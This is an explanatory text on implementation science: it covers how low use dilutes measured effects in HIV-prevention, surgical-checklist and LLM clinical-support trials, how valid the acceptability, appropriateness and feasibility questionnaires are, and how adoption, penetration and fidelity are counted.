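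The product works best with quantities that have units. A manager can multiply the number of eligible people by penetration, by the effect at the fidelity staff achieve, and by the number of years the service lasts. If the strong method prevents 5 illnesses per 100 users, reaches 30% of 10,000 eligible people a year and lasts two years, it prevents 300 illnesses. If the weak method prevents 1.5 per 100 users, reaches all 10,000 each year and lasts five years, it prevents 750. Cost belongs in a separate comparison, as the amount spent to prevent those illnesses. The working group's main point, that managers should weigh use along with effectiveness, holds whether the terms are added or multiplied.

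### HIV-prevention pills that stayed in the bottle

Trials of pre-exposure prophylaxis, in which people without HIV take antiretroviral drugs to avoid infection, show why a study needs a good measure of use. Two large trials among African women found no protection, while a third trial of the same drugs found a great deal.

FEM-PrEP was the first to report. In *Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women*, Van Damme, Corneli and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania to a daily pill that combined tenofovir and emtricitabine, or to a placebo. There were 33 new infections with the drug and 35 with the placebo. About 95% of the women said they usually or always took their pills, and counts of leftover pills suggested that they had taken 88% of them. But blood tests found signs of recent pill use in fewer than 40% of the uninfected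 women tested in the drug group.

VOICE was a larger trial, reported in *Tenofovir-Based Preexposure Prophylaxis for HIV Infection among African Women* (Marrazzo, Ramjee and colleagues, 2015). In it, 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe received tenofovir pills, the combined pill, a tenofovir gel or a matching placebo. None of the three products clearly reduced infections. The women reported using their product about 90% of the time, but laboratories found tenofovir in only 30% of blood samples from the tenofovir-pill group, 29% from the combined-pill group and 25% from the gel group. In each group, at least half of the women tested never had detectable drug in their blood.

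In Partners PrEP, by contrast, Baeten, Donnell and colleagues studied 4,747 couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV and the other did not (*Antiretroviral Prophylaxis for HIV Prevention in Heterosexual Men and Women*, 2012). They counted 52 new infections with the placebo, 17 with tenofovir and 13 with the combined pill.

| Trial (combined pill against placebo) | Change in the rate of infection | Drug found in blood |
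|---|---|---|
| FEM-PrEP | 6% lower (from 41% lower to 52% higher) | Under 40% of women tested |
| VOICE | 4% higher (from 27% lower to 49% higher) | 29% of samples |
| Partners PrEP | 75% lower | About 82% of samples from people who stayed uninfected |

Adjusting for dilution shows that the VOICE result provides little information about the pill's own effect. If the share of women using the pill matched the 29% of samples that contained the drug, the lower end of the interval, a 27% reduction in risk, corresponds to a 93% reduction among users (0.27 ÷ 0.29). The upper end corresponds to more than two and a half times the usual risk among users. The trial was therefore compatible with both near-complete protection and serious harm. This calculation is rough because a blood test detects only recent doses, and a woman who took a pill just before her clinic visit would count as a user.

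Weaker drug effects in women are unlikely to fully explain the null results in the other two trials, since women in Partners PrEP had 71% fewer infections with tenofovir and 66% fewer with the combined pill. But the trials differed in more than pill-taking. People in Partners PrEP knew that their partner had HIV and often had that partner's support, while many women in the other two trials were young and unmarried. Biology may also play a part, because tenofovir reaches lower concentrations in vaginal tissue than in rectal tissue, which leaves women less room for missed doses. Low use is still the best explanation for the null results, but the researchers could reach that conclusion only because they had kept blood samples. From self-reports alone, women would have appeared to take an effective drug as directed and still catch HIV.

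### The surgical checklist and the missing measurement

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The researchers also tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2%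 to 56.7%. The study had no control hospitals, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

Ontario pressed its hospitals to use surgical checklists and to publish their compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and in three months afterwards. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The hospitals themselves had reported using the checklists in nearly every operation.

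Lucian Leape, an American surgeon and patient-safety researcher, wrote in an editorial the same year, *The Checklist Conundrum*, that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams had not used it. A nurse can tick every box in a few seconds while the surgeon scrubs in another room, and a hospital that must publish its compliance has a reason not to look closely at whether teams did the checks.

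The dilution arithmetic shows how much non-use Leape's explanation requires. The eight-hospital study found a 36% fall in complications. In Ontario, the confidence interval for the odds of a complication ran from 10% lower to 3% higher. If the checklist prevents 36% of complications where teams use it, and complications in Ontario fell by at most 10%, then introducing it raised genuine use by at most about 28 percentage points (10 ÷ 36). The same calculation for deaths, which fell by 47% in the first study and by at most 20% in Ontario, gives about 43 points. So Leape's explanation is possible only if the hospitals' figures for checklist use were far too high or many teams had already been doing the same checks.

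Other explanations are possible. Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, so there was less harm to prevent, and three months may be too short for a surgical team to change its habits. The 2009 result may also have overstated the benefit. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what happened in the operating theatres, and the Ontario study had no observers there to record it.

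Completion records alone can't show whether a checklist works when teams use it. Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of the Introduction of the WHO "Surgical Safety Checklist" on In-Hospital Mortality*, followed 25,513 adult patients at a Dutch hospital. After the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 56% lower than before for patients with a fully completed checklist, but no lower for patients with a partly completed one or none. This difference doesn't establish that completing the checklist prevented deaths, because teams are most likely to skip items in emergencies, such as when a patient is bleeding badly at night, and such patients die more often whether or not the checklist is completed.

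The Ontario dispute also shows how "they didn't really use it" can become an excuse. If supporters of a method can say this without evidence after every disappointing study, no study can count against the method. Researchers can prevent this by deciding beforehand what will count as use and having someone other than the user record it.

### An AI tool for clinicians in Nairobi

In a study at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, researchers could see from the computer records whether clinicians acted on a tool's advice. They could also compare the tool's effect before and after managers worked to get clinicians to use it.

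The tool, AI Consult, uses a large language model to check a clinician's notes during a patient visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may then ignore the advice. An earlier version ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically.

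*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that followed, in which Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. The main analysis compared 20,589 visits to the 57 clinicians who had access with 18,990 visits to the 49 who did not. Physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which group each visit came from.

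For the clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes and recording its verdicts without displaying them. The researchers could then count the alerts these clinicians would have seen. Penda's main measure of use was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last verdict on some part of the visit was red. If clinicians read the alerts and act on them, this share should be lower in the group that can see them.

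At the start, it was about the same in both groups, between 35% and 40%. The tool was running in every visit, so counting installations or visits covered would have shown complete uptake. But clinicians were hardly acting on its most serious warnings. Slow software delayed the advice for many of them. Others usually wrote up visits late, so the patient might have gone to collect medicines before the tool could check the prescription.

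Penda treated the first month, February 2025, as an induction period. It trained clinicians at the outset but did little else to encourage use. From March it supported the tool actively. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its value and coached others, managers tracked who acted on alerts, and each clinician learned how their own "left in red" rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without. The tool's effect on errors changed as follows:

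| Reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool | Induction period | Period of active support |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

If the study had stopped at the end of February, the researchers would have had no clear evidence that the tool improved diagnosis or treatment, because the confidence intervals for both reductions included zero. They might have concluded that language models don't help experienced clinicians much. The "left in red" figures would have suggested another explanation, that clinicians weren't responding to the advice.

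Korom and colleagues take the difference between the two periods as evidence that active support helps. It is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because clinicians were randomly assigned to get the tool but all got the support at the same time. During February, Penda also rewrote the tool's prompts, adjusted its alert thresholds and cut its average response time to under three seconds, and clinicians gained a month of practice. Any of these changes could have raised the effect without coaching. The reduction in errors in the choice of tests was also slightly smaller in the second period, which doesn't fit the explanation that active support increased the tool's effect.

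The difference between the periods is also uncertain. For treatment errors it is 8.4 points, but a rough calculation from the two published intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to about 17 points. A cleaner test would randomly assign clinicians to no tool, the tool alone, or the tool with active support. This would be one form of the hybrid study that Handley and colleagues recommend, which examines effectiveness and implementation together.

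The correction is also hard to apply to such a tool because "use" is hard to define. During the study, the share of visits in which the tool's *first* verdict was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access but hardly changed among the others. Those with access seem to have learned from earlier alerts. A clinician who now takes a patient's temperature without prompting benefits from the tool even in a visit where it shows no warning. A researcher who counted only responses to alerts would miss this benefit, and would exaggerate the benefit of each response by dividing the effect by the response rate.

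Even the better results are based on physicians' judgments of the quality of care from notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the tool's group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

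One death shows how a correct method can go unused. During the induction period, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool produced several red alerts that advised the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. At that time, red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw these alerts.

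In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tool would keep patients from getting worse. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians were assigned the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

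Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during this trial. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that uneven engagement may have weakened the effect, but regard the design as a fair test of the tool under routine conditions.

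The trial is good evidence that introducing the tool in this way doesn't prevent treatment failure on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if clinicians followed the advice every time. We can't estimate that effect by dividing the observed effect by the 19.5% rate of full adherence, because partial adherence may also have helped and the rate covers only visits with red alerts. Treatment also failed in only about 20 patients per 1,000 without the tool, so even flawless advice that every clinician followed could have prevented no more than that. Low use and little room for improvement would both produce a result like this one, and the published figures don't separate them.

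### Users who differ, and methods that nobody can use

When a trial disappoints, looking only at the people who used the method can mislead, because people who use a method as directed tend to differ from those who don't. *Influence of Adherence to Treatment and Response of Cholesterol on Mortality in the Coronary Drug Project* (1980) is the best-known demonstration. Researchers in that American trial gave men who had survived a heart attack either clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or a placebo. Among men on clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, against 24.6% of those who took fewer.

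That gap isn't good evidence that the drug works, because men on the placebo showed a similar one. Among them, 15.1% of the faithful takers died, compared with 28.3% of the others. An inert capsule can't have saved them, so the faithful takers must have been healthier or more careful in other ways. Death rates were almost the same when all the men were compared by assigned group, at 20.0% for clofibrate and 20.9% for the placebo.

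Dividing by the difference in use avoids this trap because it starts from randomly assigned groups. But it estimates the effect only in people who used the method because of the offer, not in those who turned it down. In the opening example, the strong method lowered risk by 5 points among the 30% who used it. The other 70% might gain more than that if they used it, perhaps because they lead riskier lives, or nothing at all, perhaps because they refused it when it didn't suit them. If everyone used the method, the average risk might fall by as little as 1.5 points or, in theory, by as much as 8.5. A manager who applies the 5-point reduction to the whole population is assuming that the people who refused the method would benefit as much, on average, as those who used it.

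The other limit is that a method may go unused because of its own flaws. Critics of Suchman's scheme argued in the 1970s that when a programme never gets going, its theory may be at fault. The same holds for a tool that skilled people can't work in an ordinary clinic, even after training, reminders and a redesign of their schedule. There is no fixed number of failed attempts after which designers must stop blaming the users, but one poorly run launch is too few, and repeated failures under different implementation strategies are strong evidence against the design.

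After the disappointing trials of daily pills for HIV prevention, researchers worked on products that would be easier to use. *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir or Daily F/TAF for HIV Prevention in Cisgender Women* (Bekker, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of an injection that a nurse gives every six months. None of the 2,134 young women and girls assigned to the injection caught HIV. Among the 1,068 assigned to the older combined pill, which few took consistently, 16 did. The injection contains a different drug, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of convenience, but it suggests how to describe the earlier results. Tenofovir protected people who took it, so the drug worked, but it arguably failed as a tablet that healthy young women were supposed to take every day for years.

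## How well do questionnaires measure acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility?

Asking people beforehand whether they would use a method costs much less than testing their blood a year later to see if they did. To ask, researchers often use three short questionnaires that Weiner and colleagues published in 2017: the Acceptability of Intervention Measure, the Intervention Appropriateness Measure and the Feasibility of Intervention Measure. Weiner and colleagues meant them to improve on the home-grown, largely untested measures that Proctor and colleagues had criticized in 2011.

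### Twelve statements and three averages

Each questionnaire has four statements about the intervention. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree"), and the average of the four answers is the score. Suppose a therapist fills in all three after her training course in the eight-session therapy for depression:

| Scale | Statements about the therapy, with her answers | Score |
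|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | It meets my approval (4), it is appealing to me (3), I like it (3), I welcome it (4) | 3.5 |
| Appropriateness | It seems fitting (5), suitable (5), applicable (4), like a good match (4) | 4.5 |
| Feasibility | It seems implementable (3), possible (4), doable (2), easy to use (2) | 2.75 |

She thinks the therapy suits her patients but doubts that she can deliver it, so her manager should look at her schedule before looking for another therapy. Averaging all twelve answers into one score, 3.6, would have hidden this difference.

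The questionnaires are free, and each takes less than five minutes. But they have no cut-off scores or norms, according to *Additional File 3. Final version of the Acceptability of Intervention Measure (AIM)*, so nobody can look up whether 2.75 is low for a newly trained therapist. Researchers set their own thresholds. *Intravenous iron for anaemia in pregnancy*, a Nigerian study, added up the four answers and classed totals from 10 to 14 as moderate. O'Halloran, Sutton and Lane-Fall (2026), in *Challenges in measuring acceptability, appropriateness, and feasibility*, counted any score above 3 as favourable. A clinic with an average of 3.4, or a total of 13.6, would be moderate by the first rule and favourable by the second. The Nigerian study's moderate band starts at an average of 2.5, so staff who lean towards disagreeing can count as moderately accepting.

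### Sorting, reading and rating again

Weiner and colleagues gave 31 candidate statements to 63 judges, of whom 36 were implementation scientists and 27 were mental health professionals. Each judge read the definitions of the three outcomes, assigned every statement to the outcome it seemed to describe, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. An assignment scored +1 if it matched the intended outcome and −1 if it didn't, multiplied by the judge's confidence. A judge who was 80% sure that "I like this EBP" described acceptability therefore contributed 0.8.

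The median score was 1 for "seems doable" and 0.8 for "I like this EBP", but 0 for "is pretty good", which could describe almost anything. "Seems reasonable", intended for appropriateness, scored −0.5 because the judges were more confident that it belonged to another outcome. Weiner and colleagues kept the five best statements for each outcome. Unlike ordinary respondents, the judges had the definitions in front of them and knew they had three outcomes to tell apart.

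In the second study, 326 members of an American association of mental health counsellors each read a vignette about a therapist discussing with a colleague whether to adopt measurement-based care (MBC). In MBC, therapists regularly measure their clients' progress and use the results to guide treatment. Weiner and colleagues varied what the therapist said, so that she rated the practice's acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility as high or low. The counsellors then rated her opinions using statements such as "She likes MBC". Weiner and colleagues used the answers to drop the weakest statement from each scale, leaving four in each.

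*Internal consistency* is how closely the answers within a scale agree. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, has a maximum of 1 and was 0.85 for acceptability, 0.91 for appropriateness and 0.89 for feasibility. For a scale of four statements, an alpha of 0.85 means an average correlation of about 0.59 between statements, and an alpha of 0.91 means about 0.72. These values are good, but a scale can easily reach them if its statements are near-synonyms. Someone who agrees that a therapy seems "suitable" is very unlikely to deny that it seems "fitting", whatever the two statements measure.

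Weiner and colleagues also used factor analysis, a technique for finding a small number of underlying opinions that could explain the pattern of answers. They compared models with three, two and one of these opinions. To fit the answers well, a model should have a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of at most 0.08.

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
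|---|---|---|
| Three separate opinions | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Two, with acceptability and appropriateness merged | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| One general opinion | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Only the three-opinion model fitted well enough to pass, after Weiner and colleagues allowed for extra similarity within two pairs of acceptability statements. The single-opinion model fitted badly, so the counsellors were recording more than whether the therapist was for or against the practice.

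For the third study, 192 of the counsellors returned a median of seven weeks later. About half read the same vignette again, to test whether their ratings would stay the same (*test-retest reliability*). Reliability was 0.80 for acceptability, 0.73 for appropriateness and 0.88 for feasibility, all above the 0.70 threshold Weiner and colleagues had set.

However, they had corrected these figures for the scales' imperfect internal consistency, which raises them. Undoing the correction with the published alphas gives roughly 0.67, 0.65 and 0.78, so only feasibility would have passed. The correction is legitimate for estimating how stable the underlying opinion is, but a manager comparing this year's scores with last year's has only uncorrected scores.

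The other half read the opposite vignette, to test *sensitivity to change*. Those who went from an unfavourable version to a favourable one raised their scores by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the scale, compared with people who read an unfavourable version both times. Those who went from favourable to unfavourable lowered their scores by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The scales can register a complete reversal of opinion, but the study didn't test smaller changes, which are presumably what a shorter form or a better reminder would produce.

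### The missing vignettes

Three outcomes that can each be high or low give eight possible vignettes. Because of a design error, Weiner and colleagues sent out only six. One missing vignette described a therapist who liked measurement-based care and found it feasible but thought it inappropriate. The other described a therapist who disliked it and found it infeasible but thought it appropriate. As a result, acceptability and appropriateness were both high or both low in four of the six vignettes sent out.

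The error affects *discriminant validity*, which is how well scales meant to measure different things distinguish them. Acceptability and appropriateness correlated at 0.77 overall, at 0.81 in the four vignettes where the two matched, and at 0.36 in the two where they conflicted. Weiner and colleagues reasonably argue that the missing vignettes would probably have lowered the overall correlation.

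But even 0.36 is a problem for the scales. If a therapist likes a practice but thinks it wrong for her patients, readers should score her high on one scale and low on the other, so one would expect a negative correlation across those two vignettes. Either the counsellors let one of the therapist's opinions affect how they rated the other, or the vignettes were less clear than intended. Weiner and colleagues call the discriminant validity of the two scales uncertain. Feasibility was easier to separate, since changing the therapist's remarks about it had little effect on the other two scores.

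The counsellors were also rating a therapist's opinions, so the figures show how well they could recognise those opinions in a text. None of the counsellors had to decide whether to adopt the practice. People may find it harder to separate their own opinions about whether a practice is acceptable, appropriate and feasible. A clinician who dreads the extra work can easily persuade herself that a practice doesn't suit her patients. That may be one reason the three ratings moved together among the Australian genetics clinicians, who were judging a service in their own programme.

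### "Promising" or "poor"?

Weiner and colleagues concluded in a 2017 article that their scales had promising psychometric properties. *Feasibility of Intervention Measure (FIM)*, an independent rating of the feasibility scale that refers to the same article, is far less favourable. It grades the scale's usability as excellent but its reliability and validity as poor, and gives it 8 of 22 points for psychometric quality.

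Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides judged different things. The "poor" grades follow COSMIN, a set of standards for studies of health questionnaires, and concern the quality of the testing, while Weiner and colleagues mainly judged the results. A weak test can still produce good figures, and a vignette about a fictional therapist is a weak test of how people judge a practice they face themselves.

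The points depend heavily on the choice of statistics. Factor analysis accounts for 12 of the 22 points, and the feasibility scale got 3 of those 12, all for the fit of the confirmatory model. It got none for exploratory factor analysis, which Weiner and colleagues had run only on the judges' sorting. It also got none for discriminant validity or for test-retest reliability, although the reported figure for the latter was 0.88. The raters did not assess responsiveness to change, although the third study had tested it.

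The rating therefore reflects thin evidence for the scale and doesn't show that the scale is inaccurate. It applies only to the feasibility scale, but that scale was the most stable and most distinct of the three in the 2017 studies, so those studies give the other two no firmer support.

### Other languages, other raters

Answers within each scale have also been consistent in other groups. *The California adverse childhood experiences screening roll-out*, a survey in primary care, reported an alpha of 0.94 for acceptability and 0.93 for feasibility. In the Nigerian study, the values were 0.85 and 0.75. The scales have been less consistently distinct from one another.

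In *Translation, Cross-Cultural Adaptation to Malay, and psychometric evaluation of the AIM-IAM-FIM questionnaire*, Salleh, Avoi and colleagues (2023) surveyed villagers in the Malaysian state of Sabah about two health programmes run with local volunteers. In the first group of 170 people, factor analysis found only one opinion underlying all three scales. The statements that the programme was appealing and that they liked it correlated at 0.97. The researchers dropped five statements that nearly duplicated others, and the remaining seven fitted a single scale when they surveyed another 235 people. A single score on that scale can't show whether villagers dislike a programme or doubt that volunteers can run it.

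The translation may have contributed to this. To make the statements clearer, the researchers added the word for "community" to several statements on both appropriateness and feasibility, which brought "suitable for the community" close in meaning to "the community can carry it out". The raters were also very different from American counsellors. They lived where the programmes operated, and more than half of the second group had no secondary schooling.

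Fioratti, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Translation, cross-cultural adaptation and measurement properties of three implementation measures into Brazilian-Portuguese*, studied 104 Brazilian patients who had received physiotherapy partly online. The appropriateness statement "seems applicable" correlated at 0.88 with "seems implementable" from the feasibility scale, but at only 0.66 with "seems fitting" from its own scale. Appropriateness overlapped with feasibility in this study, whereas it had overlapped with acceptability in the American vignettes. Appropriateness may be the hardest of the three to measure separately.

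Fioratti and colleagues counted the high correlations between the three scales as evidence of validity, because they had predicted moderate to strong correlations. But three copies of the same scale would also meet that prediction, so the correlations don't show that the scales measure different things.

Their repeat survey, after one to two weeks, is more useful because these patients were rating a treatment they had received. Reliability was 0.65 for acceptability, 0.62 for appropriateness and 0.79 for feasibility. These values are lower than the corrected American figures but very close to the uncorrected ones, although the two studies used slightly different statistics.

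Fioratti and colleagues also calculated how much one person's score must change to exceed measurement error. Converted to the five-point average, this threshold is about 1.0 point for acceptability, 1.3 for appropriateness and 0.8 for feasibility. The American counsellors' scores changed by about that much when they read the opposite vignette. A change in one clinician's score is therefore weak evidence that their view has changed, but errors partly cancel in a group. For the average of 50 raters, the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.2 points.

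Interviews in Denmark help explain why the statistics overlap. Rasmussen, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Danish translation and cultural adaptation of three implementation outcomes of healthcare innovations*, asked 33 health workers to think aloud as they filled in the scales. The workers generally found the wording clear, but they found statements within a scale so alike that they reread them and doubted their answers. Three people left "seems like a good match" blank because they couldn't tell whether it meant a match with patients, staff or the health system. Rasmussen and colleagues report that German respondents in *Psychometric Testing of the German Versions of Three Implementation Outcome Measures* had also found the statements very similar, though the German researchers recommended keeping all four per scale.

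Most of the Danish participants wanted a single statement for each outcome, which would be quicker but less reliable. If two acceptability statements correlate at 0.59, one alone has a reliability of about 0.59, compared with 0.85 for all four together.

Some researchers have changed a questionnaire's questions but kept its name. *A new treatment approach to conduct disorder and callous-unemotional traits*, a study of a virtual-reality treatment, replaced "possible" and "doable" in the feasibility scale with "resource efficient" and "deployable". Parents in *Implementing a community-based parenting support intervention with migrant families* responded to three statements on acceptability, two on feasibility and none on appropriateness.

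*Lay Counselor Perspectives of Providing a Child-Focused Mental Health Intervention for Children* left out the appropriateness scale in Kenya because it didn't cover whether lay counsellors and their workplaces were suited to delivering the treatment, which the researchers needed to know. That was sensible, but when researchers alter a scale's statements, a feasibility score of 4.2 in one study may not mean the same as 4.2 in another.

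### When nearly everyone agrees

Among the Brazilian patients, 66% gave the highest possible score for acceptability, 63% for appropriateness and 64% for feasibility. A scale can't distinguish between people who all get the top score, and Fioratti and colleagues used 15% as the threshold for concern about this *ceiling effect*. (The percentages fit a total of 122 patients better than the 104 reported, so they are best treated as approximate.) The patients had attended about 20 sessions on average, and people who disliked the treatment had probably left before then.

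O'Halloran and colleagues describe a milder case in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. Clinicians rated a proposed metronome that would help staff give breaths at the right rate during resuscitation. The median answer to every statement was 4, and between 24% and 34% of clinicians chose the top answer. They call this a ceiling effect, but most clinicians could still have given a higher rating. The percentages are also for single statements, while the 15% rule is for total scores. The ratings were forecasts, since the clinicians had only a description of the metronome.

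A more practical problem was that clinicians did not always finish the survey, which they started 133 times and completed 107 times. All but one of the unfinished surveys ended at the grid of twelve statements, although only three questions and a short description came before it. Earlier surveys in the unit had used the same statements, so some clinicians may have been tired of them. If those who gave up were less keen on the metronome, the published scores are too high, but the survey was anonymous, so there is no way to check.

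When scores are generally this high, a low score is more informative than a high one. An average of 4.5 could reflect real enthusiasm, politeness, or sceptics not finishing the survey. An average of 2.5 from newly trained staff is unusual enough that a manager should ask them why.

### Do the scores predict use?

The scales would be most valuable if early scores predicted which staff would go on to use a method. Weiner and colleagues planned to test this by surveying many providers who had to decide whether to adopt a practice, then checking who adopted it. *Resilience Coaching for Adolescent Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain*, a 2025 trial protocol, described the scales' ability to predict as still under evaluation.

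A study from the same year comes close to such a test, and it found no link between scores and use. *Do Provider Characteristics and Perceptions Influence the Adoption and Implementation* (Diaz, Milner and colleagues, 2025) followed 124 providers at community mental health centres in California who had trained to deliver a treatment for sleep problems. They filled in the three scales straight after the training and also rated their willingness and confidence. Diaz and colleagues then counted the patients each provider referred, the sessions delivered per patient and the patients who completed treatment.

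The three scores, together with willingness and confidence, explained 3 to 4% of the differences between providers on each count. Four sets of random numbers would explain about 3% in a sample of that size. The study still can't rule out a useful link, because providers referred 3.2 patients on average and the confidence interval for one extra point of acceptability ran from 2.2 fewer referrals to 2.2 more.

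The study also had little chance of finding a link. Average scores after training were between 4.56 and 4.66, so there were few low scorers to compare with the high scorers. The analysis included only providers who had volunteered, enrolled and treated at least one patient. They had all adopted the treatment, in that they had used it at least once, so Diaz and colleagues could examine only how much more they used it. The data excluded any provider who disliked the training and never treated anyone, which is the kind of provider a manager would most want to identify in advance.

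After adjusting for the other ratings, Diaz and colleagues unexpectedly found that providers who rated the treatment as more feasible after training later rated it as *less* acceptable. They suggest that these providers may have come to see the treatment as too shallow. The result could also be a statistical artefact, because a model with several closely related scores can produce a spurious negative coefficient for one of them.

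Providers' profession predicted how many patients they referred better than their ratings did. Occupational therapists referred about seven patients each and marriage and family therapists about three, although the two groups' ratings after training did not clearly differ. Diaz and colleagues suggest that sleep is a more established part of occupational therapists' training and work. But only six providers were occupational therapists, so one or two who referred many patients could account for much of the difference.

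## How are adoption, fidelity, cost, penetration and sustainability measured?

Acceptability, such as whether a therapist likes a treatment, is a *latent construct*, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. Researchers have to infer it from her answers to several questions and check that the answers agree. They need no such check for the number of patients she has treated with the treatment, which they can look up. Lewis, Fischer and colleagues (2015) argue in *Outcomes for implementation science* that formulas suit penetration and cost better than questionnaires do. Evaluators can use either approach for adoption, fidelity and sustainability, because they can count uses, watch sessions or ask staff.

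Counts can mislead if an evaluator counts too early, divides by the wrong number of people, or trusts a form that staff filled in mainly to satisfy a manager.

### Adoption needs a date

In the invented case of the ten clinics, 80 of the 100 clinicians had tried the depression questionnaire by the end of the year. Suppose that 20 had tried it after one month and 55 after three. All three figures correctly measure adoption, so "55% adoption" means little without a date. The count also cannot fall, because a clinician who used the questionnaire once in January and never again still counts as an adopter in December.

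Researchers also disagree about what counts as a first use. *Implementation of suicide bereavement support* describes an earlier review by Lattie and colleagues, in which studies measured adoption by the number of downloads or uses. Downloads are weak evidence of adoption because people often download an app and never open it. *Implementation outcomes and strategies for depression interventions in low- and middle-income countries* reports a stricter measure from a Nigerian pilot of depression care, in which researchers found that 95.2% of the trained nurses were actively delivering the programme.

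To measure timing, the Stages of Implementation Completion (SIC) divides the work of introducing a programme into eight stages, from the first contact with a site to the point where the site delivers the programme competently. Each stage lists activities, such as hiring staff or holding the first training session, and the evaluator records the date the site completed each one. These dates show the furthest stage the site reached, the share of activities it completed, and how long it took.

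The three measures are more useful when read together. Suppose one clinic completes 18 of 20 preparatory activities in 300 days and another completes 10 of 20 in 90 days. The second clinic looks better on speed alone, but it may have been faster because it skipped half the preparation. The furthest stage also shows where a site gave up, which a record of "not adopted" doesn't. However, a date shows only that a training session took place, and the evaluator needs other evidence to know whether anyone learned anything.

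### The denominator of penetration

Penetration is a share, so it depends on who counts as eligible. In an Indian project described in the same review of depression programmes, 53% of patients who tested positive for a common mental disorder received a first session of psychoeducation. This figure leaves out everyone whom staff never tested and everyone whose disorder the test missed. If staff had tested 60% of patients and the test had detected 70% of cases, about 22% of all patients with a disorder would have received a session (0.60 × 0.70 × 0.53).

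*Implementation Strategies for Web-Based Apps for Screening* includes a study that used another restricted denominator. It divided the number of patients who completed an online health assessment by the number of eligible patients who were approached. A practice can score 100% on this measure if it approaches only ten patients and all ten complete the assessment, even if it has a thousand other eligible patients.

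A penetration rate can be ambiguous even when its denominator sounds complete. *Strategies to improve implementation of cascade testing in hereditary cancer syndromes* covers programmes that offer genetic tests to the relatives of people with an inherited risk of cancer. It defines penetration as participants divided by the total eligible population, and reports rates from 10% to 100%, with an average of 52.4%. The eligible population could mean every relative at risk or only those whose telephone numbers the patient provided. Some of the variation may therefore come from differences in who was counted, and a reader can't compare two programmes without knowing which relatives each one included.

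### Who fills in the fidelity checklist?

*The Elusive Search for Success* (Shepherd, Geerligs and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual ways to measure fidelity as self-report, direct observation, and checklists that raters complete from audio or video recordings. The studies in the reviews used a similar mix. Those in *Implementation research on osteoarthritis in Asia*, for example, used either checklists completed by the people running the sessions or structured observation.

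Self-report is cheap and can cover every session. But a therapist rating her own session may be influenced by what she meant to do, and tick "reviewed the homework" after one passing question. She has another reason to be generous if her supervisor reads the form. In the disappointing HIV-prevention trials, blood tests showed far less use than the women reported. The gap may be smaller for therapists, who aren't trial patients, but an evaluator can't tell whether it is from their reports alone.

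An observer avoids the exaggeration in therapists' self-reports but usually sees few sessions. If a rater watches ten randomly chosen recordings and finds the key exercise in seven, the 95% confidence interval for all sessions runs from 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to between 60% and 79%. Neither sample is much use if therapists choose which recordings to hand over, or follow the manual only when recorded. A sensible compromise is to collect self-reports for every session and have someone else rate a random sample, which shows how much therapists exaggerate.

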